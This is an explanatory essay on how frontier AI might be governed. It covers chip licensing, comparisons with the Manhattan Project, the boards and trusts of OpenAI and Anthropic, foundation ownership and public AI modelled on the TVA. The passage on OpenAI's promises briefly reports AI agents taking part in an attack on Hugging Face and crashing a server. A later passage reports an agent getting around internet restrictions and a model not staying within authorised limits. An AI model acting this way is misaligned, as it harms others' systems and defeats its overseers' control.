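That limit would soon be out of date because algorithms and chips improve. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to train a dangerous model, and the government requires a licence for any group of that size. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every year, and chips double in speed every two years, about 1,600 chips will be enough after four years. The government would have to lower its limit 64-fold and would probably end up licensing many harmless businesses. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but the reduction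 was far smaller.

American rules prevent Chinese firms from buying the most advanced chips but not from using those located in other countries over the internet, according to LaC News24. The government could require data centres to check who their customers are. Chessen and Martell add that China can make up for some of the shortage with larger numbers of older chips and more efficient methods.

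Finally, each bomb needs its own plutonium, but a model needs to be trained only once, and anyone who obtains its weights can copy them. They still need chips to run the copies, so a chip shortage would limit how many they could use at once. Controls on chips can therefore help a government to monitor or delay the largest projects, but they are a poor basis for the kind of monopoly that Congress created in 1946, especially since the United States does not control the main chip factories as it controlled Oak Ridge and Hanford.

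### Speed and copying

Poneman writes that government laboratories have traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD plan to release new AI chips every year. A government that fixed its design at the start would open a machine several generations old. It could avoid this by choosing commercial chips late in the project, and Poneman urges the laboratories to adopt more private technology.

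Companies can be inflexible too. Google's purchase commitments will limit its options for years. But unlike the planners of the Fifth Generation project, it can change how it uses its computers without answering to a finance ministry.

A lead in AI may also be short. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American atomic bomb, but open AI models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months. Chessen and Martell argue that knowledge of AI has spread irreversibly since researchers introduced the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. They think trying to restrict this knowledge would probably fail and slow American progress. Their argument is convincing for published methods, but companies can still keep their model weights and newest training methods secret for a time.

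### Borrowing the prestige of past successes

Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, object that people who compare AI with the Manhattan Project or Apollo "borrow the authority" of programmes that succeeded. Politicians rarely call for an AI version of less successful state programmes to develop ambitious technologies, such as Clinch River or the Fifth Generation project. Comparing AI with a famous success can make almost any budget seem reasonable before anyone has shown that the two cases are alike.

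Such comparisons can also give a misleading idea of success. The Manhattan Project produced a working bomb, but many of its scientists had no say in how the government used it. In the Franck Report of 1945, physicists in Chicago warned against using the bomb in the war, partly because they expected an arms race. The government dropped two bombs on Japanese cities anyway. Martin and Halina see this as the strongest similarity with AI, because the people who build a technology often have little influence over those who decide how to use it.

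Part of their argument is out of date. They wrote around 2019, when no AI project had a budget close to the Manhattan Project's $30 billion in modern money. Investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013, according to a Reuters estimate cited by TechRadar (2026). But most of this money is private, which supports their point that AI developers have different incentives from wartime scientists.

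Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, people found many uses for it, and governments regulated it later. This comparison still leaves room for public ownership, since France nationalised its electricity companies after they had built much of the system. But it makes a secret crash programme seem less natural than regulating or buying what already exists.

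The grid also suggests that governments can protect military secrets without controlling a whole industry. Armies rely on commercial steel and electricity, and keep only their weapon designs secret. If AI is a similar general input, a government could keep only its military uses of AI secret. The case for controlling the models would be stronger if a model could cause a disaster without further engineering.

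Poneman agrees that the comparison with the Manhattan Project soon breaks down, but he thinks some of the institutions that grew out of it are still worth copying. Private contractors run the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories under government supervision. One of them, the Idaho National Laboratory, helps competing companies develop new reactors while keeping each company's secrets from the others. A similar laboratory could test unreleased AI models from rival developers. It would need expert staff and strict confidentiality.

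A partial analogy can therefore be useful if the old institution solved a problem that AI also has. Poneman also suggests a comprehensive law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. This needs more care, because copying that Act would also reproduce its conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it. Poneman helped to run the department that would gain influence from his proposals, though his description of the laboratories does not depend on that.

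### How AI compares with the conditions for success

A government can address some of AI's difficulties, for example by creating a safety regulator or setting an end date for a programme. Others, such as the difficulty of measuring general intelligence, come from the technology itself, and a government cannot remove them. The table applies the seven conditions for success to the AI industry in late 2026, mainly in the United States.

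| Condition | Does AI meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can stop the funding, but it is otherwise secure | Fails | Most of the money is private, so officials can't withdraw it, and investors may do so at any time |
| The buyer can judge the work | Unclear | Government laboratories have some experts, but most specialists work for the companies |
| Rivals try different approaches | Meets | Several companies and countries compete, though Chessen and Martell warn that most private money goes to similar kinds of AI |
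| People outside the programme can check whether it has met its goal | Unclear | They can test specific tasks, but there is no agreed test for general intelligence or safety |
| A separate body regulates safety | Fails | No US federal agency licenses frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors |
| The people who oversee the programme answer to the public | Fails | Company directors answer mainly to shareholders, although elected governments can pass laws that bind them |
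| The government decides in advance when it will end the programme or hand it over | Unclear | This would depend on the law that set up a state programme, and private development has no planned end |

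## Can a charity or company bind itself to a mission against its investors?

Some charities have developed important medicines without any investors to resist. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. People called it the March of Dimes because it asked Americans to post ten-cent coins to the White House. The foundation paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine at the University of Pittsburgh.

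In 1954 the March of Dimes spent about $7.5 million, roughly $90 million in today's money, on a trial of Salk's polio vaccine that involved some 1.8 million children. It also ordered $9 million of vaccine before anyone knew the results, so that drug companies would keep their factories running. The US government took the same kind of risk on Covid vaccines in Operation Warp Speed. Salk's vaccine worked, and American polio cases fell from almost 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

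The foundation left manufacturing to companies. In April 1955 one of them, Cutter Laboratories in California, accidentally sold batches of polio vaccine that contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Although a charity had set the goal, the public still depended on government inspectors to check the factories.

The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit in Geneva, also relies on partners to make its drugs. Médecins Sans Frontières and several public research institutes founded it in 2003 to develop treatments for people too poor to interest drug companies. One of its products, ASAQ, combines two existing malaria drugs in a single pill, which the French company Sanofi agreed to sell without a patent. The initiative also developed fexinidazole, a compound that a company had abandoned decades earlier, into the first sleeping sickness treatment taken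 entirely as pills.

The initiative estimates that it can develop a treatment from existing drugs for €4 million to €32 million, and an entirely new drug for €60 million to €190 million, including the cost of failures. Estimates for commercial drugs are often $1 billion or more. This comparison overstates the initiative's savings, because its partners contribute compounds and staff time, and the commercial estimates usually include the cost of tying up investors' money for years. Even so, the initiative has produced about a dozen treatments that the market had not supplied.

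Neither charity needed tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its stock market listing and a private share sale in November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), enough to pay for roughly 500 new drugs at the top of the initiative's cost range. Donors rarely give such sums and, as Hansmann pointed out, a non-profit cannot sell shares. A mission-led developer of frontier AI therefore has to take investors' money and find some way to limit their influence.

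### OpenAI's charity and its investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity with a mission to ensure that AI benefits humanity and no duty to make money for anyone. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but the charity received only a fraction of that.

In 2019 OpenAI, a charity, set up a company under its control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and the charity would get anything above that. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI had become enormously profitable, and until then investors wanted the same things as investors in any other company.

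The charity's board tried to use its power in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

The investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but they could offer the staff jobs elsewhere. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Money was probably not their only motive, since many were loyal to Altman and the board barely explained its decision. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it needed the staff to run the company.

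OpenAI later proposed to end the charity's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who here are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After a year of negotiation, OpenAI completed a different plan in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation and dropped the cap on investors' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and could receive more if the company's value rose enough.

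A 26% stake would not normally give a shareholder control, so the Foundation also holds a special class of shares that lets it choose the company's directors. The attorneys general attached several conditions to the deal:

- Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
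- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can require precautions or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to stay off it too.

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which only has to balance its purpose with shareholders' interests. In the earlier release example, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $1 billion the company could earn. But they would still have to estimate the danger, and a director who wanted to release the product could settle on a low estimate without mentioning money.

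### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by members of two advocacy groups, considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public. In September 2026 it graded OpenAI on 20 commitments and found that the company had kept or presumably kept 13 and potentially broken three. The other four were partly kept, unclear or not yet due. This is a fairly good score from a critic, but many of the 13, such as staying in California, are easy to keep.

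The three doubtful commitments, which are more important, are to put the mission first in safety decisions, give the Foundation enough resources, and have a majority of independent directors. On safety, the campaigners point to July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of its tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

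This does not show that anyone put profit first, because the staff may have misjudged the danger, as the charity's trustees did in the earlier example. The campaigners do not know whether anyone told the safety committee about the warnings. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no evidence that it has its own staff. So it would struggle to discover a problem that the company's managers had missed or kept to themselves.

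The two boards also had almost the same members. By September, a month before the deadline, the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had added two directors in July, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The Foundation's directors are therefore mostly checking their own decisions when they oversee the company.

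The Foundation also has a commercial incentive. Not For Private Gain put its stake at close to $200 billion, so a 10% rise in OpenAI's value would give the Foundation another $20 billion for good causes. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, about 0.5% of the stake. An American private foundation would generally have to spend 5%, or about $10 billion, though shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell quickly.

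Musk asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He had helped to fund the charity, left its board in 2018 and later founded a rival, xAI. In May 2026 the court dismissed his suit because he had brought it too late. It did not decide whether the charity's leaders were entitled to build a commercial company on its work.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company, so it never had to answer to a charity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its directors must also consider the people its conduct affects.

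The duty to balance these interests leaves directors wide discretion. Under Delaware law, courts will generally accept any informed decision that a reasonable person could have made, provided the directors have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person harmed by an unsafe model could not use this law to sue the directors.

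Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust, to appoint directors who would take the mission seriously. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, the company said when Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

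Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that pays no money but lets it elect directors. The original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, was for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
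|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | The trust |
| Two | Common shareholders, who had chosen Dario and Daniela Amodei | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes going to the founders |
| One | Preferred investors, who had chosen Yasmin Razavi | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes going to the founders |

Accounts of the seventh seat differ because the listing changed how it is filled. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) correctly described a seat reserved for preferred investors. But under the final prospectus, which Libnanews' *Anthropic* summarises, all shareholders with a general vote elect the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders hold most of those votes, so they effectively control all three seats, as NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* says.

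The founders' majority comes from one special share, which belongs to a company owned by Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five other founders. The share's number of votes isn't fixed, but adjusts to make up 50.1% of the total. If the public's shares carry 10 billion votes, it carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issues more shares, the founders' votes grow too. Investors who bought every share on the market would still have only 49.9% of the votes.

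Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the special share, so four can usually decide, as Protos reports in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Without a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders. Dario Amodei therefore lacks the sole control that some founders of listed technology companies have.

The trust cannot dismiss him directly either. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can only elect and remove its own directors. If the three directors elected by the founders voted against replacing the chief executive, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote in favour for the motion to pass by four to three.

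The trust could also lose its majority if one of its seats is empty. When loops wrote in October, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side. Under the company's rules at the time, the chief executive decided tied votes. The trustees therefore need to fill vacancies promptly if they want control.

### How secure is the trust?

The founders and shareholders can dissolve the trust, but according to NPR this requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore prevent the dissolution, though this gives the trust little protection if the founders are united against the trustees.

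Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" in an argument over delaying a model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the listing document, also concludes that together they can overrule the trust. Employees receive a separate class of shares that pays nothing but lets them vote on a limited set of matters. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its interest in safety and might defend the trust. But they also hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped force their board to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive by threatening to quit.

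The founders also have a great deal of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each of them, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $2 billion. Their pledge to give away most of their wealth weakens the incentive to protect the share price but does not remove it, because a higher price would also let them give more.

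The trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, Anthropic takes back the special share after a further 450 days, without paying for it. Ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so nobody could replace all the directors at once. For the foreseeable future, though, the trust has much less protection from the founders than the founders have from investors.

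Investors without votes can also influence a company. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing if certain conditions are met. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it. Many such partners hold non-voting shares, but a company that depends on a supplier's deliveries still has reason to listen to that supplier.

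Readers of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* debated whether the trust could hold Anthropic to its mission against its investors, at a time when it elected only one of five directors. One argued that Google and Amazon would not have invested if the trust or the staff could really impose a pause of months or years. Another replied that investors often risk losing everything if the possible gains are large enough. The reply is reasonable, since Anthropic warned in its listing document that its mission might reduce profits, and investors still bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026) at $83 each. They may have believed the warning and accepted the risk, or they may have doubted that Anthropic would ever put its mission ahead of profits.

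### What did the companies do when safety was expensive?

The clearest evidence that OpenAI's structure affects its decisions comes from the Musk trial. Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that other releases had slipped because it wanted more information. He said nobody had resisted. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long, so the delays could have cost the company very little or a great deal.

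OpenAI's later pauses were more visible. In August 2026 it paused some training and testing because its next model, Astra, was close to the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during tests.

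These decisions fit OpenAI's mission and delayed products it had spent heavily to develop, but an ordinary company might have made them too. The Hugging Face attack had exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and political scrutiny, and businesses are unlikely to trust an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also had an internal policy on dangerous capabilities before the attorneys general imposed their conditions. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee ordered any of the pauses or managers decided on them.

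OpenAI's decision to delay its own listing is open to similar readings. The company postponed it until 2027 and cited growing doubts about the safety of AI models among its reasons, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026). But staying private also protects managers from a falling share price for a while, and it may have been a bad time to ask investors for money because the company's agents were in the news for breaking into other people's computers.

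Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model, but it removed that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The obvious explanation is that a pause would let rivals take its customers.

Anthropic's defenders can also argue that removing the promise to pause is consistent with the company's mission, because pausing may make the world less safe if a careless company then overtakes a careful one. Dario Amodei has argued that refusing to build the technology could leave it to authoritarian governments. This is a serious argument, but it would be just as convenient for a company that wanted only profit. A mission to develop AI responsibly can justify both making the promise and removing it, so the mission's wording alone does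 little to restrain the people who interpret it.

Mowshowitz reads the listing document as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, on the day of the listing, to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's models were safe. Investors had the listing document when they decided what to pay.

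Other decisions suggest that Anthropic does sometimes give up money. In April 2026 it restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. It released a version with more safeguards in June. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, credits the agreement between the trust and the founders for the delay, but adds that they felt they were "leading the pack". If no rival had a model as good, Anthropic gave up less by waiting.

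Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Negotiations broke down in February, and the government declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Refusing was probably the more expensive choice, and it came in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The refusal may have helped the company keep employees and customers who objected to such uses. It may also reflect the founders' own convictions, in which case we can learn little from it about the trust.

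A better test would be an open disagreement between a mission's guardians and the people running the company. OpenAI had one in 2023, and the guardians lost. Nobody has reported a case in which Anthropic's trustees overruled its founders. The trustees and founders may have agreed on everything, or the trustees may have avoided a dispute they expected to lose.

### The case for purpose trusts

A purpose trust can hold a company's votes while others receive its profits, which is useful for a company that needs far more capital than donors will provide. In 2022, the family of Patagonia's founder gave all the clothing company's voting shares, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust and the other 98% to a non-profit that uses the dividends for environmental work.

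Supporters argue that a company under such a trust can keep its purpose after its founders die or sell their shares. A well-meaning founder's heirs can accept a high offer. A trust has no owner who could get rich by selling, and a hostile buyer cannot gain control by buying shares. If competing AI companies all had trusts with real power over them, they might also find it easier to agree on a slowdown, because none would fear that shareholders would replace its directors for taking part.

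A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue trustees for neglecting their duties, as they could in an ordinary trust, so someone else has to enforce its purpose. The trust's founding document may give that job to people close to the company. Anthropic had not published its trust agreement when loops described the structure in October, so outsiders could not check who had that power. A charity is easier to hold to account in this respect because an attorney general can investigate it, as one did with the OpenAI Foundation.

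Trustees who choose their own successors may also grow complacent or share the same blind spots. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A former central banker can judge whether managers are honest and finances are sound, but deciding whether a model is safe to release takes different skills. Trustees without those skills would have to rely on the company's own experts.

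### What foundation-owned firms show

Denmark has much longer experience of separating control from investment. Foundations there control several large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77% of the votes, because its shares carry extra voting rights. Foundation-controlled companies are rare in the United States, partly because a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from owning more than 20% of a business.

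Foundation ownership does not seem to harm companies much. Steen Thomsen and colleagues at Copenhagen Business School found that about 60% of Danish foundation-owned companies survived for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. Foundation-owned companies make broadly similar profits to ordinary firms and tend to borrow less. But founders usually give a foundation a company that is already healthy, which may explain part of the difference in survival.

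These results answer the objection that nobody would run a company properly without owners who profit from it, but they do not show that foundations make companies safer, because the studies mostly measured survival and financial performance. Foundation-owned companies also sell beer, insulin and shipping, in markets where a six-month delay seldom lets a competitor take over the industry. The patience that helps them survive might not last in a race to build the most capable AI.

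Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found in 2013 that foundation-owned Danish companies performed better when the foundation was more separate from the company's managers, for example by having its own board. The study measured profitability, but independence matters at least as much for safety. The finding supports the attorneys general's demand for more OpenAI Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, though two is a small share of the Foundation's board.

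Foundations can also use their power for commercial ends. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out most of Novo Nordisk's board because it thought the directors had reacted too slowly when the company lost ground to an American rival in weight-loss drugs. The foundation had the votes to replace them and did so within weeks, whereas OpenAI's charity failed to replace its chief executive in 2023. But the Danish foundation wanted the company to compete harder, so investors and managers had much less reason to resist than they would if a foundation ordered an AI company to stop selling its best model.

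## Can publicly built AI offer an alternative to commercial AI?

A government can leave AI companies as they are and build a rival service. Kim wants an AI version of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the public power company that Congress set up in 1933. The TVA is a useful precedent because President Roosevelt wanted it to change how private companies behaved as well as serve its own customers.

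### A yardstick for private prices

In the early 1930s most American power companies had no local competitors. They charged high prices and seldom ran lines to farms, where they expected little profit. In 1930 only 10% of farms had electricity, compared with about 85% of other homes, according to *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley* (Neuburger, 2024). In the Tennessee Valley, fewer than 1% of farms had it.

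Electricity customers could not easily tell whether a private company's price was fair, because they did not know its costs. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) describes the remedy Roosevelt promised in a campaign speech in September 1932. A public company would sell electricity as cheaply as it could, which would give customers a "yardstick" for judging private companies' prices. Towns could also act on the comparison by buying the local network and taking their power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA).

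The TVA's first prices were too low to cover its costs with the few customers it had, but its economists expected low prices to increase demand enough to cover them. Suppose a dam costs $10 million a year to own and run, however much electricity people use. To cover that cost, the TVA would have to charge 2 cents per kilowatt-hour if it sold 500 million kilowatt-hours a year, but only 1 cent if it sold a billion.

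Between 1933 and 1936, electricity use doubled in most of the areas the Tennessee Valley Authority served, according to Financial History (2022). Nearby private companies, including Alabama Power, cut their own prices and also sold more electricity.

Two national studies seem to disagree about whether public ownership lowers electricity prices. Emmons (1997) looked at cities of at least 50,000 people in 1930 and 1942 and found that public ownership, competition and regulation each lowered prices. *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity* (Kitchens and Jaworski, 2016) used data on more than 15,000 markets and found only a small difference between public and private prices in 1935 and almost none in 1940.

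Both can be right, because if the yardstick worked perfectly, private companies would cut their prices to match the public ones, leaving no gap. Kitchens and Jaworski favour a similar explanation, that companies kept prices down because towns might otherwise take over the local network. But prices could also be equal if public power made no difference, so the price gap alone cannot settle the question. Emmons's earlier article, *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition* (1993), concluded that Roosevelt's use of competition worked better than ordinary regulation of monopolies.

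### Who paid for the cheap electricity?

Private companies complained that the comparison was unfair. Time's *T. V. A. Rates* summarised their usual argument that a public plant pays no taxes or interest and sets nothing aside to replace worn-out equipment. The TVA tried to answer this complaint in advance when it set its prices. It was harder to decide how much of each dam's cost to charge to electricity customers, because the dams also controlled floods and made the river navigable, and no formula gives a single correct way to divide the cost. If a dam costs $100 million, the TVA could charge those customers $40 million or $80 million of it.

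FEE's *The TVA Idea*, by a free-market critic, argues that the TVA assigned too much of its construction costs to flood control. By July 1947 the TVA had assigned $153 million to flood control, although it had valued the protection at only about $36 million. If so, taxpayers paid for part of the electricity. The TVA later raised its estimate of the protection's value, an increase the critic attributes mainly to inflation and growth in the valley.

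Historians also disagree about the first prices. One account that Neuburger cites calls the value the TVA placed on its first dam "essentially arbitrary", while another says the prices rested on operating records from that dam and from public plants elsewhere. In 1984 a federal appeals court described the yardstick idea as something of a failure because utilities' prices are hard to compare. The TVA therefore put pressure on neighbouring utilities but did not prove what electricity should cost.

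The TVA's effect on the region's economy is also disputed. Income per person in the valley rose from 44% of the national average to 61% in the TVA's first twenty years, but other parts of the South were catching up too. Kitchens (2014), in *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development*, compared counties over time and found that the TVA had little effect on growth. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti, whom Welton and colleagues cite, found that the TVA raised productivity substantially.

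### How the competitor became a monopoly

In 1959 Congress let the TVA sell bonds but stopped it from expanding beyond the area it already served. Neighbouring private companies had asked for this limit, known as the "fence", because they feared losing customers to cheap public power. The TVA then borrowed heavily to build nuclear reactors, many of which it later cancelled. By the late 1990s it owed about $26 billion.

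The town of Bristol, Virginia, left the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in the 1990s for a private supplier and expected to save about $70 million over seven years. The TVA threatened to sue and tried to take away the town's large industrial customers. Bristol returned in 2008, after market prices had risen. In 2019 the TVA offered the local utilities it supplies twenty-year contracts that renew every year and require twenty years' notice to leave.

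Neuburger argues that the TVA sought so much power over its customers because it had large debts and many political enemies, so it needed buyers who couldn't leave. It stopped receiving federal money for its power business in 1959 and for everything else by 1999. A public body that depends on sales revenue has a commercial incentive even without shareholders.

The TVA still sells cheaper and cleaner electricity than private utilities in the region, according to Welton and colleagues. But it has resisted wind and solar power even where they would cost less, and it planned to greatly expand gas power when President Biden wanted all American electricity to be clean by 2035. Congress and the White House had gradually given up most of their means of directing it.

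### What would a public option for AI include?

Supporters of *public AI* want governments to provide some of what people now have to get from AI companies. In *Policy 101*, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir recommend publicly owned computers, data and models, as well as more AI experts in government. The argument for public AI differs at each layer of the technology.

- Computing power. University researchers can seldom afford enough of it to study large models. A public data centre could give them time on its machines and require them to publish the results.
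- Data. Companies have little reason to collect text in languages whose speakers can't pay much. A public body could do so, and could also look after sensitive material such as health records under rules agreed with the people concerned.
- Models. A public developer can publish its training data as well as its weights, so that others can check or rebuild the model. It can also serve a country that dislikes what foreign models tell its citizens. GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts the South Korean government. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, report that this encouraged Korean efforts to build a national model. It also shows a danger, since a government that pays for a model may want it to repeat the government's views.
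- Services. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, say that technology companies have spent billions of dollars on choosing which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less on improving veterans' benefits. A public service could start with the benefits.

Supporters disagree about whether public AI should compete with companies. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that competition from public AI will make companies offer better prices. *Public AI* says that governments should reduce their dependence on companies and meet needs that companies neglect, rather than try to build rivals to commercial systems.

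The yardstick is harder to copy in AI than in electricity. A kilowatt-hour from the TVA lit a lamp as well as one from Alabama Power, so customers only had to compare prices, but AI models differ in what they can do. Suppose a hospital can pay a company $10 for a job or use a public model for $3. The company has to cut its price if the job is summarising letters and both models do it well, but it can keep charging $10 if the job is finding security flaws in the hospital's software and the public model misses most of them. Companies that give away their models' weights already put some pressure on prices, which leaves less for a public model to add.

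### Four ways to build it

Governments have gone about this very differently. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, sort their programmes into four approaches.

| Approach | How it works | Example | Dependence on commercial suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | The government buys or accepts AI services from companies | The US research resource | Deepens it |
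| Networked collaboration | The government funds universities and non-profits to share equipment and research | Empire AI in New York State | Reduces it |
| State-corporate fusion | The state or its rulers own or invest in AI companies | China, United Arab Emirates | Deepens it, though the state gains influence over the companies |
| Public option | The government pays for a service and runs it | Japan's ABCI computing system | Reduces it |

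Outsourcing is the quickest approach because the companies already have the equipment. But the government's own staff learn little from it, so they are less able to judge the next contract. State-corporate fusion gives officials more say over what the companies build, but it can lead them to protect those companies from competition or regulation. It may be hard to tell whether an official who has invested in an AI company is acting for the public.

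Universities and public agencies that run their own systems are more independent, but they still have to buy chips. When British researchers designed Dawn, a supercomputer at Cambridge, they chose Intel's chips over Nvidia's because they did not want to be tied to one supplier, and programs written with Nvidia's software tools are hard to move to other companies' chips. They still depended on a large American company, but could switch to another supplier more easily.

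Yew and colleagues describe a market in "sovereign" AI, in which companies sell governments data centres, cloud services and language models with the promise of national control. In 2024 Nvidia showed its investors a world map of the sovereign AI projects it was involved in. These products may meet a need, such as keeping citizens' data inside the country, but the buyer can end up depending on the seller for chips, updates and repairs.

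Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave British and American companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East. The host countries were legally sovereign but had little control over their main industry. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to extract a resource, while AI companies offer to supply a technology. They recommend measuring how much technology the seller actually transfers. One simple test would be whether the country's own engineers could keep the system running for a year if the supplier left.

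### What governments have built so far

Most public AI programmes offer computing time, and only a few have produced a model. The table gives figures that the programmes and their governments have announced, mostly in 2025.

| Programme | Money | Computing power | Output | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot, United States | Agency budgets and company donations | Federal supercomputers and donated cloud time | Access for researchers | More than 400 research teams by August 2025 |
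| Genesis Mission, United States | $320 million announced in December 2025 | Supercomputers at the national laboratories | A shared platform for scientific AI | Laboratory scientists and their partners |
| CalCompute, California | Depends on a vote by the legislature | A public cluster, still at the planning stage in 2025 | A plan due by 1 January 2027 | Meant for researchers and start-ups |
| Apertus, Switzerland | 20 million francs for the wider research initiative | Up to 4,096 Nvidia chips on a public supercomputer | Two open models | Anyone |
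| AI Factories, European Union | About €10 billion from 2021 to 2027, including supercomputers | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | Computing time, data and advice | Mainly researchers and smaller firms |
| IndiaAI | About $1.2 billion over five years | About 38,000 chips, which companies own | Cheap computing time, datasets and Indian-language models | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies |

The American research resource shows how far a public programme can depend on private firms. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The pilot that began the next year relied largely on contributions, including cloud time from Amazon and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that it is therefore not truly public.

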